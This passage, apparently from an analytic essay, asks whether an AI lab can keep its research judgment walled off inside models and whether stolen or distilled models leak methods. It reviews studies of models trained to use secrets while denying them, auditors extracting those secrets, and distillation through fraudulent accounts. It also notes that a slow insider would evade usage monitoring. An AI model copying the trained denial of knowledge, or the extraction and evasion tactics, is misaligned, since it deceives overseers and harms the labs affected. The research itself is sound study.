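GRAM has another advantage for tacit knowledge. Documents are labeled by where they came from, so nobody has to specify what can be learned from them. A security officer could send every ALPINE record to the ALPINE module, along with any lessons in those records that no one has ever put into words. Premise 1 is then much less of an obstacle, because the officer doesn't need a list of secrets.

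The labelling doesn't even have to be complete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the text, the model with a module off was about as good on the restricted subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. When they instead filtered the labelled text out of the training data, the resulting model was about as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Even 60% is a lot, probably because a model can learn much of what a specialised subject requires from general text.

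That overlap would be much greater for AI research, because a laboratory's private experiments and the published literature concern the same methods. A core that learns from the literature will learn much of the same judgment. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the ability being removed overlaps heavily with one being kept. They also measured success only by how well the models predict text, and didn't test whether the separation survives later training such as reinforcement learning. Because restricted text sometimes updates the core, GRAM lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee that a secret stays in its module.

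Modules that form on their own during training would not separate ALPINE's secrets from general research competence. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model in which groups of experts form without any labels. To save memory, the model can run with only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, which lowers accuracy on that subject by about one percentage point. But the groups follow subjects such as mathematics or code, and ALPINE's secret recipe has the same subject as every published paper on training recipes.

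### Facts in a database

Some language models keep facts in a separate store and look them up as they write. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes how to train one. Software first finds facts in the training text and copies them into a database. Looking up France and "capital", for example, returns "Paris". The model then trains on text containing the lookups and their answers, but the loss excludes the answers. Training therefore rewards the model for making lookups at the right moment, but never for remembering "Paris".

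*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the lookup more flexible. When the model needs a fact, it outputs a marker. Software then finds the entry in the store that best matches the model's internal numbers at that point and inserts its text. With 360 million weights and about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, the model scored 21.2 on a test of difficult factual questions. With the store switched off, it scored 0.7, close to the 0.3 of an ordinary model trained on the same text. It understood language about as well as the ordinary model.

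Deleting entries also made the model forget the facts in them. After a deletion, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned the facts. This is much closer than Peng and colleagues came to a model that gets its facts from outside, although the models are small and most of the facts are the kind found in an encyclopedia. *KARLA* (2026) describes a version for organisations that already have a database, such as a laboratory with experimental records.

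But these designs isolate facts, which isn't enough for experimental records. The results are the obvious part of a record to move into the store. If training ignores the results, the ranker in the 40-run example can't learn from them. It would have to look up the comparisons each time, which is the same as having them in the prompt. If training does use the results, the judgment goes into the weights, and deleting the store won't remove it. So a laboratory can't use this method to teach a model judgment from results while keeping that judgment in the database.

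The remaining text could also reveal what the database is meant to hold. Suppose a note says that the team dropped easy-to-hard ordering just before its largest run. Even if the software moved every measured number into the database, a model trained on the note might still learn that this ordering is bad for large models.

Another design puts the lookup inside the model, as a trainable memory beside the usual layers. When researchers switched this memory off in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The curvature edit also harmed recall more than reading. The effect on scientific reasoning is less clear. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) found that in biology and chemistry, this kind of memory corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Feldman and colleagues point out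 that people can't directly read or edit such memories, so a laboratory couldn't open one and delete a particular secret.

### The price of a wall

The objection refutes the argument's conclusion. A laboratory can keep a model's private research judgment within a compartment by controlling who may use which records or modules, without having to state any of the lessons behind that judgment. Putting records in the prompt is safer than using modules today, because nobody has shown that a module can fully contain what a model learns through reinforcement learning.

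With this approach, the laboratory can't give the benefit of its experiments to people who lack clearance for them. They get the general model, which may be very good but will rank some proposals less accurately. The available figures for this loss range from slight to severe, and none comes from a frontier laboratory's own archive.

A laboratory could measure what it loses by restricting access to its records. It could hold back the results of its latest 100 experiments and ask a model to rank the proposals for them under four conditions: with no records, with one team's records, with every team's records in the prompt, and after training on all the records. The difference in accuracy between the second and third conditions is what one team loses because it can't see the others' work. The difference between the third and fourth is what the laboratory loses by keeping its records out of the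 weights. If this last difference is large, the laboratory may prefer to train the model on the records and let only people cleared to see all of them use it.

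## Whether a model's judgment gives away the method

Even if a laboratory trains its research model on all its records and lets only fully cleared staff use it, someone may steal the model or pass on its answers. According to premise 4, whoever uses or copies the model benefits from the laboratory's methods, even if the model never states one. An outsider might learn a method by asking the model or by working it out from the model's choices. The outsider might also use or copy the model's skill without learning the method.

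### Asking a stolen model

Banerjee thinks stolen weights would teach a thief little about building AI beyond the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. He also expects that a thief who can take the weights has probably already taken many of the laboratory's secrets. He makes an exception for models that trained on internal documents or keep learning while in use.

One reader replied that today's leading models don't reveal the insights behind their own training to users, and doubted that their training data contains those insights. The reader thought that even a copy of a model taken before the later stages of training might not reveal them. The weights might still give some clues to the architecture and training data, in line with RAND's footnote.

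Banerjee and his reader disagree less than they seem to, because the reader is thinking of models that never saw the secrets, while Banerjee's exception covers models that did. A research model falls between these cases if it trained on experimental records but never on a document that states the conclusions. A thief could get the conclusions by asking such a model only if it can put into words what it has learned only from examples.

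### Rules that no example stated

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with hidden facts. In one task, they trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". No training example identified the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. When they asked which city the number stood for, the model named it correctly 56% of the time on average.

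In another task, GPT-3.5 trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14. It could write definitions for most of them but struggled with more complicated ones. A third task used coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and each training example showed only individual flips. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers used the probabilities the trained models gave to identify which coin each had trained on, and were right in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

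GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and could not reason in writing. This suggests that it had worked out the hidden facts during training rather than when it was asked the question.

The coin example is the closest of these to a laboratory's experiments, because a single noisy result reveals very little. The ranker in the 40-run example would have a harder task, with only 20 comparisons to learn from. A method that the laboratory had used in thousands of experiments would leave many more examples. The most valuable secrets may therefore be the easiest for a model to put into words.

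Models also seem to do worse when a hidden fact has no name. In these tasks, each fact had a label that researchers could use in their questions. In another task, the examples came from two unnamed functions, and the models had to pick the right pair from a list. They did better than the baseline but still poorly. A lesson that nobody at the laboratory has noticed has no name either, so a thief wouldn't know what to ask about.

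Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with the complicated facts that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now very old.

### Models that describe their own choices

A ranker learns preferences, which are more like a habit than a hidden fact, such as the identity of a city. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, without describing them that way, and found that the models could afterwards report which tendency they had.

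Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this to preferences with exact numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of some kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats. The options differ in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character prefers the one with the higher score:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

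Here $x_i$ is how much of feature $i$ the option has, and $w_i$, a random number from −100 to 100, is how much the character values that feature. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −40, and the other features are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 32 = 22. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26, so he chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceiling.

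The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing the models the weights, which is almost exactly how the ranker learned. They then asked the models how heavily each feature counted and compared the answers with the weights implied by the models' own choices.

| Model | Correlation before learning the choices | After learning them | After practice at reporting |
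|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the last column, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. Someone who questioned a model like this would get a rough and partly wrong account of its preferences.

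Smaller models may give no useful account of their judgment. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights learned to make the right choices for invented characters, but they tended to report the opposite of the preferences they had learned. A model with 32 billion weights reached a correlation of 0.83 between its reports and its learned preferences without any practice at reporting. The ranker that Mule and colleagues trained has 8 billion weights, and the LM2LM proposer has 27 billion.

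Other recent results are less favourable to self-reports. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid certain ingredients when it described dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the forbidden ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The paper concludes that the model had trouble listing its constraints on request but had not lost all access to them. If the ranker were similar, it might answer a question about easy-to-hard ordering but fail to list the lessons it had learned.

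*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. On one test, the model's self-reports became more accurate after such training, but so did predictions made without consulting the model, because the training had made its behaviour more typical. This is a smaller problem in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, because the preferences there were random and a typical answer would usually be wrong.

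Some models can partly state what they have learned from outcomes alone, so premise 4 is broader than it needs to be when it allows for a model that never states a method. This ability also weakens premise 1, because the laboratory can question its own model before a thief does and test each reported lesson with new experiments.

### Models trained to keep a secret

A laboratory might train its model to refuse questions about its lessons. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied how well such refusals hold. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

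- One gave hints about a secret word.
- One followed an encoded instruction in its prompt.
- One gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex.

Neither the secret word nor the user's sex appeared in the training data, so two of the three kinds of model had to infer their secret from examples.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. With the best methods, it correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time. Every method was largely ineffective at finding the secret word in the main test when the auditor asked directly. The best methods used only the model's input and output text, while methods that examined its internal numbers helped less.

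The high success rates are for easy targets. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, had only two options when guessing the user's sex, and got five guesses at the instruction. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets from longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. A rival laboratory would at least know which subjects to ask about, since it works on the same problems. The results give little reason to rely on refusals alone.

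The secret-word model had another weakness. Anyone could sometimes guess the word from its hints, without getting the model to admit anything.

### Sixteen proposals

A ranking is also a kind of hint, and we can calculate how much information it holds. Suppose an outsider gives the ranker 16 proposals and gets them back in order of merit. There are 16! possible orders (16 × 15 × 14 × … × 1), or about 21 trillion.

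The outsider could get the same order by repeatedly asking whether one proposal is better than another. Each answer can at best halve the number of orders that are still possible. With 44 answers, the outsider could distinguish at most $2^{44}$ orders, about 17.6 trillion, which isn't enough. The minimum is therefore

$$\lceil \log_2(16!) \rceil = \lceil 44.25 \rceil = 45$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Peczarski (2011), in *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements*, uses this bound, and *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proves that even 45 comparisons can't guarantee the full order. It takes 46 in the worst case.

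A single ranked list can therefore hold as much information about a laboratory's preferences as 44 separate yes-or-no answers. But an outsider can't tell the reasons for the ranking from the list. If easy-to-hard ordering comes 15th, the laboratory may have found that it harms every model, or only large ones, or only models that train on a certain kind of text. The ranker may also have learned a bad habit from one unlucky run.

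Someone who already suspects that model size matters needs far fewer questions to find where the ranker's verdict changes. For example, they could choose 16 sizes from 100 million to 15 billion weights, each about 40% larger than the last. If the ranker favours easy-to-hard ordering at the smallest size, rejects it at the largest, and switches only once, the switch must fall in one of the 15 gaps between sizes. Asking about a size near the middle rules out about half the gaps, so four such questions are enough to find the right one.

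The answer would look more precise than it is. The ranker's training included only four sizes, so any turning point more exact than the gap between two of them is a guess. Some of its answers may also be wrong. If each had a 77% chance of being right, like the verdicts of Mule and colleagues' ranker, and the errors were independent, all four answers would be right only about 35% of the time. But the outsider could use the answers to decide where to look, then check them with a few training runs on either side of the suspected turning point.

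A ranker's choices can reveal a method to someone who knows what to vary. But if the laboratory's secret is an idea no outsider has had, an outsider can't include it in the list given to the ranker.

A model that writes proposals gives away much more, because the idea is in the proposal. Anyone who read the LM2LM proposer's suggestions could have seen which models to use its favoured optimizer on, without an explanation. Whether such a model "states" the laboratory's methods makes little difference, since it recommends them.

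### Using the skill without learning the method

A thief who only wants better research may not care how the model was trained. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A rival that stole it could speed up its own research just as much without learning the training method. Premise 4 is therefore hard to dispute for stolen weights, because the weights themselves contain the skill.

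But having a method's benefit is less useful than having the method. Suppose a new optimizer changes the model size at which easy-to-hard ordering stops helping. The laboratory that discovered the effect knows it depends on size, so it can repeat its 40 runs and correct the ranker. A thief who has only the ranker doesn't know there is anything to check, and may keep following outdated advice. The thief could retrain the ranker on new results, but would first have to run the experiments.

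A rival can also copy a skill by distillation, without stealing the weights. In the usual form, the rival sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the term originally meant only training the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal enough of those probabilities for a rival to do this.

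To copy the ranker, a rival would collect its rankings. A list of 16 proposals contains 120 pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2), so 89 lists would supply as many labelled comparisons as Mule and colleagues used for training (10,619). Many of those comparisons would be redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, ranking A above C adds no information. A list holds only about 44 independent yes-or-no answers, so 240 lists is a fairer estimate.

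The student might then rank proposals much as the laboratory's model does, even though nobody at the rival company had learned about the 40 runs. It would also learn the teacher's mistakes, because it would be trained on the teacher's verdicts rather than on measured results.

Nobody appears to have tested this with a laboratory's private research judgment. LM2LM comes closest, because its proposer learned mainly from another model's scores, but the experiments weren't secret.

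### What Chinese companies copied

The largest known cases of distillation involve Chinese companies and American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said these campaigns were the core of the companies' development strategy and broke the American firms' terms of use.

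China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private, telling American officials in July that distillation was a standard way to develop AI, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

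People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it is useful early in training but far from the main driver of progress, and that stopping it wouldn't hamper the Chinese laboratories much.

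Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* gives a reason to take more seriously the idea that a model's judgment gives away the method. Companies that distil other models want the models' written reasoning steps, and the ability to reason this way is among the most expensive to develop. Interconnects accepts that distillation can bring large gains in particular skills but doubts that it was crucial, partly because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's outputs can't replace most of the work.

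Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation could let a laboratory do several times more with its computing power, though probably not ten times more, and describes the evidence as patchy. Distillation copies some skills better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into much smaller models, one with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, and 33.8% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. It isn't clear whether research judgment would copy as well as the mathematics did or as poorly as the science.

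NSA, CISA and FBI list mostly general abilities, such as reasoning, writing, mathematics, software engineering and acting as an agent. They also list reinforcement learning and "SFT optimization", which refers to training a model on examples of good answers. These entries could mean that the companies used the outputs in those stages of training, or that they wanted help improving the stages. Either way, nobody has shown that a laboratory's own research methods passed to a rival through its model's outputs.

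Epoch AI distinguishes copying methods from copying abilities. Methods spread when researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct a rival's work from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In cases like this, a successful model gives rivals a reason to persist, just as the Glasgow physicists had a reason to persist once they believed the Moscow readings.

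One of the cases does involve judgment. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. GPT-6-sol had the same role in LM2LM. DeepSeek's use was small, at about 150,000 exchanges in total, and Interconnects predicts that its effect will be negligible. But grading gives a student model the teacher's opinion of the student's own work, and a rival could collect opinions of research proposals in the same way.

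There is also a little evidence on whether general distillation transfers research taste. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 still did far worse on TasteVal than Fable 5.1, a close relative of Fable 5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Moonshot may never have asked Claude for research advice.

A laboratory can make this kind of copying harder by not selling access to its research model, since a rival would then need the weights or an insider. The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. That would catch copying that takes millions of exchanges, but an employee who asked for ten rankings a day would have 240 after 24 working days, and the requests would look like ordinary work.
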